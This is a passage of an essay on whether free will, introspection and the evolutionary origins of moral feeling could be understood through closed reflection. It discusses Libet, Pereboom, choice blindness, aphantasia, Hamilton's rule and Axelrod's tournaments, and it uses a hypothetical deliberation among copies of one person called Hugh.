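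Strawson's argument doesn't depend on determinism. If a random event in someone's brain tips a decision one way, they are no more responsible for it than for the roll of a die. The accumulator model therefore does little to support libertarians about free will, even though it gives random activity a role in when people move. It makes sense to let chance decide when to move in Libet's task, but if a random fluctuation made a judge send someone to prison, nobody would call that an exercise of free will.

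A compatibilist can answer that ordinary responsibility doesn't have to be ultimate. We blame a driver for looking at a phone, and we don't first ask whether the driver created their own character. Derk Pereboom challenges this answer. He imagines that neuroscientists secretly manipulate a man's brain so that he reasons selfishly and decides to commit a murder. The man acts on his own desires and can respond to reasons, so he meets the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility, but most people feel that he isn't responsible. Pereboom then changes the cause of the man's selfishness. In the second case neuroscientists program him at birth, in the third a strict community trains him to be selfish, and in the fourth he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom argues that the man is no more responsible in the last case than in the first, because he controls none of the causes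 in any of them.

Some compatibilists, including Michael McKenna, reply that the man may be responsible even in the first case if he satisfies all the conditions. Others look for a difference between being manipulated and having an ordinary past. One could judge Pereboom's argument without knowing anything about readiness potentials. If a new experiment found that conscious intentions come a second before any brain preparation, Strawson and Pereboom would not have to change their arguments, because the intentions would still have causes that nobody chose.

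### Reasoning from the records of 1983

Suppose a group began a closed deliberation in 1983, with Libet's paper among their starting evidence. People commonly believe that they consciously start their own movements because that is how it feels. Libet's experiment seemed to undermine this reason by showing that the feeling comes too late. Later experiments changed what that finding meant, but the group would not have learned of them however long they deliberated.

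They could still have done much of the philosophical work. Compatibilism was centuries old, and anyone could question whether a free intention must have no earlier causes. They could also have noticed that choosing when to flex a wrist differs from choosing what to do with one's life, since Libet and colleagues pointed out the difference themselves.

They could even have worked out the main idea behind the accumulator model. Psychologists already explained some decisions as random walks that end at a threshold, and Libet and colleagues considered whether such a process might explain their results. They rejected the idea because they thought something in the brain would still have to change when the averaged readiness potential began. The coin example shows that this is a mistake, since an average can begin to climb without any change in the process behind it. Correcting the mistake requires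 only mathematics, and computers in 1983 could have run the necessary simulation. Schurger and colleagues published theirs nearly three decades later. They mention that somebody had earlier suggested a similar role for spontaneous brain activity, but that others ignored the idea because it was part of a dualist theory of the mind.

If the deliberators had found the mistake, they would have known that random fluctuations could produce a ramp, but they could not have checked whether fluctuations produced the one in Libet's data. His team could measure the readiness potential only as an average of 40 movements, so they could not see how activity rose and fell before each one. Nobody had yet interrupted participants with a click at random moments, or compared trivial choices with donations of $1,000. The deliberators could have concluded only that if the early readiness potential is random drift,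 Libet's results do not show that the brain decides before the person is aware of it.

If people deliberating with the records of 1983 missed the mathematical point, as nearly everyone did at the time, they might have done worse than people with only the records of 1980, despite having more evidence. Only the later records included an experiment that seemed to show that awareness comes too late, and a long deliberation could have led people to build more and more conclusions on it. People who started today would know about the accumulator model, but not whether it will survive the next experiments on mice and motor cortex.

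## Can people find out by reflection why they choose as they do?

Libet's experiment and its successors mostly concerned when people decide to move. For a long reflection on values, it matters more whether people know why they decide as they do. Suppose Hugh concludes that his village should turn away some refugees because, he says, the well can't supply any more people. If the real cause is that he dislikes their accent, he might want to withdraw the conclusion, but he would first have to discover that cause. In a closed deliberation nobody outside can observe him, so he and his copies have to trust their own account of their reasons.

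*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) argues that only experiments on people can settle how human biases would affect AI safety methods that rely on human judgment. Its main example is debate between AI systems, with people as judges. If the judges drop a bias once a debater points it out, debate could improve on their unaided opinions, but if they prefer arguments that support the bias, debate could strengthen it.

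### Split-brain patients

Some evidence comes from people whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain, to treat severe epilepsy. Each half receives what the eyes see on the opposite side, and in most people the left half controls speech. If a picture appears briefly to the left of where such a patient is looking, only the right half receives it, so the patient usually can't describe it.

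In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a teenage patient known as P.S. two pictures at once. The left half of his brain received a chicken's claw and the right half a snow scene. They then asked him to point to cards that went with what he had seen. His right hand, which the left half controls, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked him why, P.S. answered that the claw goes with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that spoke had apparently not seen the snow, but he stated this explanation as fact.

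Psychologists use the word "confabulation" for giving a false explanation without intending to deceive anyone. Gazzaniga attributed it to an "interpreter" in the left half of the brain that makes sense of whatever the person does, and thought everyone has one.

Yair Pinto and colleagues questioned part of this account in 2017. They tested two split-brain patients, who could detect and locate shapes anywhere in view, about equally well whether they answered aloud or with either hand. If the speaking half of the brain had no information about the left side of the scene, the patients should have failed to report shapes there aloud. They still had trouble comparing shapes on opposite sides. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception without creating two conscious people. *Visual integration across fixation* (Pinto, Villa and colleagues, 2023) likewise distinguishes automatic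 processes, which are split, from conscious ones, which stay unified. However, *Hemispheric disparity theory*, a speculative paper from 2026, argues that the unity is only apparent.

If Pinto and colleagues are right, P.S. may have known more about the snow scene than Gazzaniga assumed, but his explanation of the shovel would still have been wrong. A more serious limitation is that very few people have had this operation, and all of them had severe epilepsy beforehand, so the claim that everyone confabulates needs evidence from healthy people.

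### Stockings and swinging cords

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, gave evidence that reflection can fail to reveal why people choose as they do. In one study they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

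In another study, 81 students memorized word pairs, some of which might make a later answer more likely. For example, students who had learned "ocean–moon" were expected to be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason, saying instead that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box.

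People also said they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from a John Updike novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib for some students made no detectable difference to how moving they found the passage. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the passage's emotional impact.

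A 1931 experiment by Norman Maier shows both mistakes, overlooking a real influence and crediting a false one. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and Maier asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Most then thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third ever mentioned his hint, even after persistent questions. One participant, a psychology professor, said the idea had come with an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Maier had also shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that hint instead of the swinging cord.

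Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked for their reasons judge which causes would be plausible, much as a stranger would, rather than consulting a memory of how they decided. They can therefore be right when the real cause is obvious. In support, Nisbett and Wilson pointed out that people who had only read a description of an experiment made nearly the same mistakes about it as participants did.

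Nisbett and Wilson admitted some weaknesses in their evidence. They had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better than the participants at predicting what would have an effect. Some people may have denied that an item's position influenced their choice because admitting it would have made them look foolish. And an inaccurate answer a few seconds after a decision doesn't prove that people could never give an accurate one.

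Later critics questioned what the stockings experiment tested. In a 2014 review of research on unconscious influences, Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that position might have affected shoppers' choices only indirectly. Shoppers may have examined the pairs from left to right and found that the last one seemed better. A woman who said she chose it because it seemed better would then be right about the immediate cause of her choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection.

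These are good defences of introspection, but they don't help someone who wants to know whether their reasons are good ones. The woman may be right that the last pair seemed better to her, but it wasn't better, and introspection gave her no hint of that.

### When people get their reasons right

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence in favour of introspection. Participants chose repeatedly between homes to rent, or in one study between films, that differed in several respects. The researchers used a computer model to estimate from these choices how much weight each person gave to each feature, and compared these estimates with what the person reported.

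The reports were quite accurate. The average correlation (1 would be perfect agreement) between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. The researchers described the rental task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted a correlation of only 0.44 on average. People were worse at reporting the method they had used, such as whether they had ignored minor features. Between 35% and 47% described their method completely correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

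Morris and colleagues also repeated Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders. They showed each observer one participant's choices and paid the observer for describing that person's reasons accurately. The participants' own reports still explained two to five times as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' descriptions did, so the participants seem to have had some information about themselves that the observers lacked.

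These results are compatible with those of the stocking study. The participants knew that rent and size were relevant, and the researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Nobody told the shoppers to watch for an effect of position. People may be good at reporting how they weigh the considerations they have in mind, but bad at noticing influences they would never count as reasons. Hugh's dislike of an accent would be such an influence. He also couldn't judge his own reliability by how insightful he feels, because accuracy varied widely among participants and questionnaires about introspection didn't predict it.

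### Defending a choice you did not make

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues at Lund University tested people's explanations in a different way. They showed 120 students 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three trials he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

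*This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014) reports that the students missed 308 of the 354 swaps (87%) at the time. They gave reasons anyway, and according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, some referred to features that only the rejected face had. When the experimenters described the trick afterwards, most students were confident that they would have noticed it. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness.

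A preference between two similar faces may not be very firm, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used moral opinions instead. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles, and others rated statements about current issues in Sweden, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. When they turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a glued slip of paper had come away, which reversed two of the statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to have strongly agreed that they should be permitted to.

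Sixty-nine percent of the participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who didn't know the participants' original opinions judged that 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had first said. People noticed reversals more often when their rating was extreme, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of ratings at the ends of the scale. Those who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing than anyone else.

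The main objection is that people may notice a swap and say nothing. They may not want to accuse the experimenter of a mistake, or may assume they misremembered. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this with 64 people by measuring their pupils, which widen with surprise. Their pupils widened more after swapped pictures, whether or not they reported the swap, and some people who had kept quiet could later say which pictures had been wrong. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed unreliable.

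So the early experiments probably exaggerated how much people fail to notice. The pupil measurements are harder to interpret for swaps that people never reported, even afterwards, and only 11 people in the first of the two experiments provided data on such swaps. A widened pupil shows that the brain registered something, but not that the person was aware of it. If they weren't, the result is another case of an influence that people can't report.

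Members of the original group have also replied to the objection. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) gave 80 people a button marked "I actually prefer the other face", so that nobody had to complain to an experimenter. They still accepted 77% of the swapped faces. In another condition, the computer dragged the cursor towards the wrong face but then showed the face the person had wanted. People rejected it 59% of the time and were about 2.6 times less likely to choose it later. Politeness does not easily explain a lasting change of preference. After ordinary swaps, however, the change was small enough to be due to chance.

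Nobody in these later studies reversed a moral opinion, so it remains uncertain how many of the people in the park had really lost track of what they thought. Even those who noticed and kept quiet argued fluently for a view they had just rejected, which makes a fluent argument weak evidence of what someone believes.

### People who cannot picture things

Reflection can also mislead people who describe their own minds correctly but assume that everyone else's are the same. In 1880 the English scientist Francis Galton published a survey in which he asked people to think of their breakfast table that morning and describe how bright, sharp and colourful the picture was. He asked scientists first, and many of them replied that they saw no picture and had always taken "the mind's eye" for a figure of speech. Other people said they saw the table almost as if it were in front of them.

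*Living and learning with a blind mind's eye* quotes Galton's conclusion that "scientific men as a class have feeble powers of visual representation". That was probably too strong, because William Brewer and Marlene Schommer-Aikins re-examined his data in 2006 and found that most of his scientists had reported some imagery. But Galton was right that people differ in their visual imagery. *An international estimate of the prevalence of differing visual imagery abilities* combines questionnaires from 9,063 people, of whom 0.9% had no visual imagery and 6.1% had extremely vivid imagery.

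Adam Zeman and colleagues named the absence of mental imagery aphantasia in 2015. *Behavioral and Neural Signatures of Visual Imagery Vividness Extremes* reports that more than 14,000 people then wrote to them, most of whom had never been able to picture anything. These people are describing a private experience, but a test with two patterns makes it unlikely that they have the same images as everyone else and just describe them differently. If each eye sees a different pattern, people are aware of only one at a time, and imagining one of them beforehand usually makes it more likely to appear first. For people with aphantasia, trying to imagine it makes almost no difference. *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia* takes this kind of result as evidence that they lack voluntary images.

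Philosophers had written about the imagination for centuries without noticing that people differ in how vividly they picture things. Hume described ideas as faint images of what we have sensed, as if this were true of everyone. In 1890 the psychologist William James complained that philosophers had assumed there was one typical human mind, and he used Galton's survey to show that they were wrong. The survey needed no special equipment, but Galton had to ask other people, because he could not have discovered these differences by examining only his own mental image of his breakfast table.

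### What copies of one person could learn

Nobody seems to have published an analysis of which biases HCH could find in itself, but we can infer some things from its definition. Hugh can't scan his brain or question people unlike him, but he can ask two copies of himself the same question in different words and compare their answers.

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When they described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble, but only 22% did when they described the same outcome as 400 deaths. Psychologists have to compare averages in this test, because different people read each version. Hugh could instead give the two versions to two copies that were identical before they read the question. If the copies disagreed, the wording would have to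 be the cause, unless their answers were partly random.

Hugh could also look for an effect of position. Suppose he has to choose among four candidates for mayor. Their names can be listed in 24 orders, and he could send each list to a different copy. If order makes no difference, all 24 copies will choose the same candidate, so six will choose the last name on their list. If 15 choose the last name, Hugh has found in himself the bias that the shoppers denied. He could also use the method that Morris and colleagues used, which requires only a large number of choices and some calculation, to compare the weights he thinks he gives to cost and fairness with those his copies' choices reveal.

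Hugh would learn things about himself from these tests, but the process would remain closed because its results, like those of a long calculation, would come from running it and not from observing the outside world.

Asking another copy to explain a choice would be much less useful than comparing what the copies choose. Nisbett and Wilson's observers found the participants' mistaken reasons plausible because they shared the participants' ideas about what influences people, and Hugh's copies share all of his. Hugh could also run a choice-blindness experiment by telling one copy that it had already decided in favour of monitoring e-mail and another that it had decided against, then asking both for their reasons. The copies might suspect a test, though, because any copy of Hugh could have thought of it.

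Comparisons could also reveal gradual changes of mind. In a 1970 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had students write essays against their own views. Writing the essays changed some students' minds, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. Hugh could avoid this mistake by keeping his earlier answers or consulting a copy that hadn't read the essay.

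Finding a difference doesn't tell Hugh which answer is right. Suppose he describes a theft to two copies of himself, telling one that the thief came from their own village and the other that he came from the next valley. If the second copy recommends a harsher punishment, Hugh has learned that he judges people from the valley more severely. He might reply that they deserve it, and the other copies would probably agree, because they all grew up with the same stories about the valley. Someone from the valley might object, but nobody from there takes part in HCH.

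Other features of Hugh's mind would produce no differences among his copies. If he has no visual imagery, neither do they, however a question is worded. If they had only the records of 1870, they might read thousands of poems about the mind's eye and take every one as a metaphor. If they started today, they would have Galton's survey and the later research on aphantasia. They would also have the unsettled argument about choice blindness. By deliberating among themselves, they could work out what would follow if people fail to notice that someone has reversed their moral opinions, and what would follow if people notice and keep quiet. They would have to test people other than Hugh to find out which is true of them.

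## How does evolution explain moral feelings?

People can report their moral feelings accurately without knowing why human beings have them. In the eighteenth century, David Hume and Adam Smith described sympathy, approval and resentment in detail, but left the origin of these feelings largely unexplained.

Hume thought that reasoning alone could not move anyone to act well. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he wrote that what is true gets only "the cool assent of the understanding", while what is honourable or generous "takes possession of the heart". He had earlier explained this response by sympathy, which he understood as catching another person's emotion. Someone who sees a stranger trap a finger in a door forms an idea of the pain, and the idea becomes vivid enough to hurt a little. He thought people approve of kindness because they share the pleasure of whoever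 benefits from it.

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith argued that we sympathize with other people by imagining ourselves in their situation. We approve of their emotion if we would feel it about as strongly ourselves. Smith pointed out that resentment can be too strong or too weak for a spectator to share. Other diners soon stop siding with a man who shouts at a waiter for an hour over a spilled drink, but they would also think badly of a man who shrugged when someone swindled his children. Smith thought we judge our own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it.

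Hume thought there was no need to ask why people have fellow-feeling, since every search for causes has to stop somewhere. Smith counted pity among the "original passions of human nature". He thought the purpose of resentment was to defend people against injury, but he credited this to the wisdom of nature's author.

### Darwin's social instincts

Natural selection offered another explanation for useful feelings. If an inherited trait helps animals leave more surviving offspring, it becomes more common over the generations without anyone designing it. But Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, denied in 1869 that it could explain the noblest parts of human morality. Hale's *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics* presents Darwin's account of morality as a reply to Wallace.

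In the chapter *Comparison of the Mental Powers of Man and the Lower Animals*, Darwin agreed with earlier writers that conscience is the most important difference between humans and other animals. But he thought that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience if it became as intelligent as a human. His example is a swallow that abandons her chicks to migrate. The urge to migrate is overwhelming while it lasts, but it ends with the journey, whereas her attachment to the chicks persists. If she could remember them after arriving in the south, she would feel remorse. Animals with language could also tell one another how to behave, and habit would strengthen the result.

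Another species' conscience need not resemble ours. Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man, and Selection in Relation to Sex* (1871) that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Worker bees drive the males out of the hive, usually in autumn, when the colony no longer needs them for mating. Darwin thought that an intelligent bee would still have a sense of right and wrong. His theory explains why a species might have a conscience without implying that every conscience would make the same demands. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, the religious writer Frances Power Cobbe criticized him for making the bees' killings moral. She was objecting to what the theory might do to the authority of conscience, which is a separate question from whether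 the theory is true.

Darwin himself saw a more serious problem in explaining how natural selection could make courage common. A man who would rather die than betray his comrades would often leave no children to inherit his courage. Darwin suggested that a tribe with many brave and loyal members would defeat other tribes, and he wrote in *The Descent of Man* that the social instincts had developed for the general good of the community. He also appealed to the affection between parents and children, and to people's experience that those who help others usually get help in return. Biologists have since turned all these suggestions into mathematical theories.

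### Helping relatives

In 1964 the English biologist William Hamilton worked out when an inherited tendency to help relatives should spread. The condition, now called Hamilton's rule, is

rb > c

Here c is how many fewer surviving offspring the helper has as a result of helping, and b is how many more the recipient has. The relatedness r is, in simple cases, the chance that the recipient shares a particular gene with the helper because both inherited it from the same ancestor.

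Suppose a woman carries a rare gene that makes her more inclined to help her relatives. She got it from one of her parents, and that parent had a 1/2 chance of also passing it to her brother, so r = 1/2 for full siblings. For her cousin to have it too, she must have got it from the parent who is related to the cousin, that parent's sibling must also carry it, and the sibling must have passed it on. Each of these has a probability of 1/2, so r = 1/8 for first cousins.

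If a woman has one fewer child because she helps a relative, the tendency to help spreads only if a brother gains more than two children from it, or a cousin more than eight. A gain of three children is enough for a brother, since 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 is more than 1, but not for a cousin, since 3 × 1/8 = 0.375 is less than 1. The tendency can spread without anyone doing this arithmetic. For example, a bird that feeds whatever is begging in its nest will usually feed its own young, although a cuckoo can exploit the habit.

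Biologists can test the rule when they can measure the costs and benefits. In 2010 Jamieson Gorrell and colleagues reported on red squirrels in the Yukon, which normally live alone. About two decades of records included five females that had each adopted an orphan. Every orphan was a relative, and the estimated benefit multiplied by relatedness was always greater than the cost to the female's own litter.

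### Helping those who help back

Hamilton's rule doesn't explain why people help strangers. In 1971 the American biologist Robert Trivers proposed reciprocal altruism, in which a helper gains because the recipient later returns the favour. In his example, a drowning man has a 1/2 chance of dying if nobody jumps in. A rescuer has a 1/20 chance of drowning, in which case both die. If their positions are later reversed and the rescued man returns the favour, each has exchanged a 1/2 chance of death for about a 1/10 chance.

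But the man who was rescued first would do even better if he walked away when his turn came to help. Trivers argued that natural selection had shaped several emotions to deal with this problem. Gratitude leads people to repay help, and indignation makes it costly to cheat them. Someone who has cheated may feel guilty and make amends before losing a valuable partner.

The American political scientist Robert Axelrod studied the same problem with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, yet two defectors each score less than two cooperators.

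Around 1980 Axelrod invited specialists to submit computer programs that would play 200 rounds against one another. He received 14 and added one that moved at random. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted the winner, tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It averaged 504 points a game, when unbroken cooperation would have earned 600. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament. Its 62 entrants knew what had won the first, but tit for tat won again. It can never outscore its opponent in a single game, but it won both tournaments because many other programs did well by cooperating with it.

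Whether it pays to cooperate with tit for tat depends on w, the probability that there will be another round. The expected scores are:

- Always cooperating: 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w)
- Always defecting: 5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w)
- Alternating, starting with a defection: 5 + 5w² + 5w⁴ + … = 5/(1 − w²)

With Axelrod's payoffs, always defecting is no better than cooperating if the chance of another round (w) is at least 1/2, and alternating between defecting and cooperating is no better if w is at least 2/3. Axelrod showed that if neither of these strategies does better, no other strategy does. Cooperation can therefore hold if players meet for at least three rounds on average.

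Tit for tat isn't the best strategy in all circumstances. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns punishing each other until another mistake interrupts them. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found in 1992 that a version that forgives about a third of defections does better when players make errors. A strategy's success also depends on the other entries. A program that retaliates only after two defections in a row would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it, but it came 24th in the second.

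### The dispute over group selection

Darwin's suggestion about brave tribes has been more controversial. In 1962 Vero Wynne-Edwards argued that many animals limit their breeding for the good of the group. George Williams and John Maynard Smith replied that animals ignoring such limits would leave more offspring than their neighbours, so selfishness would usually spread within a group faster than selection between groups could remove it.

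Both effects can operate at once. Suppose, for example, that two groups have 100 members each, and that everyone would have 10 offspring if nobody helped. Each helper gives up one offspring and provides every member of its group, including itself, with an extra tenth of an offspring.

| | Helpers at the start | Helpers' offspring | Others' offspring | Helpers among the offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
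| First group | 80 of 100 | 1,360 | 360 | 79% |
| Second group | 20 of 100 | 220 | 960 | 19% |
| Both groups | 100 of 200 | 1,580 | 1,320 | 54% |

The share of helpers falls within each group but rises overall, because the group with more helpers has more offspring. If the groups stayed separate, helpers would eventually disappear from both. They can keep increasing only if new groups keep forming in which helpers are again concentrated.

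Hamilton's rule gives the same result if r measures how much more often helpers are grouped with helpers than non-helpers are. In this example, a randomly chosen member of a helper's group is a helper 68% of the time, compared with 32% for a non-helper's group, so r is 0.36. Each helper provides a total benefit (b) of 10 offspring at a cost (c) of 1, so rb − c is 2.6, which equals the difference between the average helper's 15.8 offspring and the average non-helper's 13.2.

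Many theorists therefore regard selection among relatives and selection among groups as two ways of describing the same process. Others disagree. In 2010 Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson argued in the journal *Nature* that biologists could do without the theory of kin selection, and 137 scientists signed a reply defending it. Researchers also need evidence about how early human groups lived, because mathematics alone can't establish whether those groups differed enough, and fought often enough, for Darwin's explanation of courage to work.

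### What sixty societies praise

If morality developed because it helps people cooperate, people everywhere should approve of cooperation. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested this prediction using anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies. They examined 3,460 paragraphs for moral judgments about seven kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Societies in which they found approval |
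|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 |
| Helping relatives | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 44 |
| Returning favours or taking revenge | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 |
| Bravery | 32 |
| Dividing a disputed resource | 9 |

Curry and colleagues found 962 judgments, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where one anthropologist reported admiration for people who steal openly, because it shows that they aren't afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk recorded approval of respect for property. They concluded that "Hume was right, and Locke was wrong". Hume had claimed that people everywhere admire much the same qualities, while Locke thought that almost every moral rule is rejected by some society.

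The method made favourable results somewhat easier to get, because coders could count a mere mention of "property rights" as approval. An independent coder at first agreed with the researchers only moderately overall and poorly on dividing resources, although they never disagreed about whether a judgment was favourable or unfavourable. In 2024 Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry used software to count moral words in descriptions of another 196 societies, and again found most of the seven values in most societies.

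The agreement is impressive, but it doesn't show that natural selection produced the shared rules. A society that condemned mutual help would have trouble surviving, so people in different places might have invented similar rules and taught them to their children. Curry and colleagues allow for this by treating morality as a collection of both biological and cultural solutions.

Their data also don't show which value takes priority when two conflict. In a comment printed with the study, the philosopher David Wong mentions Confucius's view that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. The later Confucian philosopher Xunzi held that a son should follow righteousness when it conflicts with his father's wishes. Both could have approved of family loyalty and respect for property but ranked them differently.

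### Monkeys and unequal pay

If the human sense of fairness has very old origins, other cooperative animals might have something like it. Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported evidence for this in *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003). They trained capuchin monkeys to hand back a small stone for food and tested five females in pairs. When both monkeys got cucumber, fewer than 5% of exchanges failed. When a monkey saw her partner get a grape for the same work, 43% failed, and some monkeys threw the stone or the cucumber out of the cage. CBS News reported that if the partner got a grape for doing nothing, the other monkey accepted the trade only 20% of the time.

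But 49% of exchanges also failed when a monkey was alone and the experimenter put a grape where the partner usually sat. Fletcher (2008) explains in *Attending to the Outcome of Others* that Clive Wynne argued the monkeys were reacting to the sight of better food, since no other monkey was being treated better. Joseph Henrich added that a monkey who refuses cucumber makes the outcome even less equal, because her partner still gets the grape. In favour of their own explanation, Brosnan and de Waal had noted that refusals tended to increase during a session when a partner was receiving the grapes, and to decrease when the monkey was alone.

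Some teams that tried to repeat the result found no effect, while *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* lists four studies that found one in capuchins. Fletcher let seven male capuchins choose between two drawers. Both gave the chooser one piece of food, but one gave a partner one piece and the other gave the partner three. As a group, the males chose the equal drawer more often when a partner was present but showed no preference when alone. When the males were analysed individually, only one had a statistically clear preference.

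The largest analysis so far, *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024), found no reliable effect of unequal treatment in the original data from 23 studies of 18 species, with 60,430 observations. Animals refused food more often when they could see something better, but giving the better food to a partner made no detectable further difference. For capuchins alone, the best estimate was a 45% or so increase in the odds of refusal, but the data were compatible with anything from a 25% reduction to more than a doubling. The analysis also left out choice experiments like Fletcher's. It is therefore strong evidence against a large effect across species, but much weaker evidence about capuchins.

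The question remains open after *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues, 2025). In the first experiment, the better food stayed in view throughout, and six bonobos still refused more often when a partner received it. A second experiment compared food from a person with food from a machine. Chimpanzees in an earlier study had refused more often when a person gave out the food, whether or not they had a partner, as if the person had let them down. The bonobos' refusals didn't follow this pattern, but they only partly fitted an aversion to unequal treatment. Refusals were also rare, with 57 in the first experiment's 1,138 trials.

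The explanation based on disappointment also has problems. In *Quantifying 'surprise' in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus apella)*, capuchins did not significantly change how much they ate when researchers secretly swapped good food for worse. But the good food was mostly raisins, which the monkeys got every day, so they may not have missed it much.

Our ancestors separated from those of capuchins about 40 million years ago, so human fairness could have evolved since then even if no monkey cares about fairness. In *Fairness expectations scaffolded the evolution of larger groups*, Ritov, Jacobs and Engelmann (2025) propose that human fairness grew out of expectations about how partners in a relationship should treat each other.

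### Explaining a capacity and explaining its content

In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that biologists too readily assume that every trait has a use and accept any plausible story about what that use is. This is a reasonable complaint about some accounts of moral feeling. Nobody can measure how guilt affected people's reproductive success 100,000 years ago, as Gorrell's team could for adoption in squirrels. Trivers's account of guilt fits what we know about people, but he devised it already knowing how people behave.

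Curry's team faces a similar difficulty. The psychologist Paul Bloom objected that people moralize about corpses and private sexual behaviour, which seem to have little to do with cooperation. Curry and colleagues replied that rules about corpses may protect others from disease, and that many sexual rules may turn out to serve cooperation too. They may be right, but if they can reinterpret every apparent exception this way, it is unclear what observation would count against their theory.

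Natural selection may also have produced moral judgment only indirectly. The biologist Francisco Ayala argued that people judge actions right or wrong because they are intelligent enough to foresee consequences, compare values and choose between alternatives. Selection favoured that intelligence because it helped with other things, such as making tools. In his view, biology explains why people have moral codes at all, while culture and history explain most of their content. Similarly, evolution explains why people can speak, but not why French has two grammatical genders and German has three.

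Experiments show how much culture can matter. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the second player refuses. Henrich and colleagues organized games in 15 small-scale societies. The Machiguenga of Peru offered 26% on average and almost never refused an offer, while the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia offered 58%. Genetic differences are unlikely to explain this gap. Offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and relied more on cooperation outside the family. Attitudes to slavery also changed within a few generations in many countries, too quickly for natural selection to be the cause.

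### What needed biology

Hume had already noticed much of the behaviour that these theories explain. In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he wrote that a man naturally loves his children more than his nephews, his nephews more than his cousins, and his cousins more than strangers. Relatedness is 1/2 for children, 1/4 for nephews, 1/8 for cousins and about zero for strangers, so Hume's order is the one that Hamilton's rule predicts. He also described two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Both would gain by helping each other with the harvest, but neither trusts the other to return the help, so they work alone and lose their crops. This is essentially Trivers's problem. The gratitude and resentment that Smith described are among the emotions that Trivers thought had evolved to solve it.

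Hume and Smith could learn all this by watching their neighbours and reflecting on their own feelings. With enough patience, they could also have found Axelrod's results, since his tournaments needed rules and arithmetic but no observations of nature. They could even have worked out a version of Hamilton's rule, that if children inherit from their parents a tendency to help, the tendency will spread when the benefits to relatives are large enough. But they had little reason to think human feelings had developed this way. Darwin had evidence for evolution from fossils, the breeding of pigeons and dogs, and the distribution of species on islands, but he still knew nothing of genes.

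## Does an evolutionary origin undermine moral beliefs?

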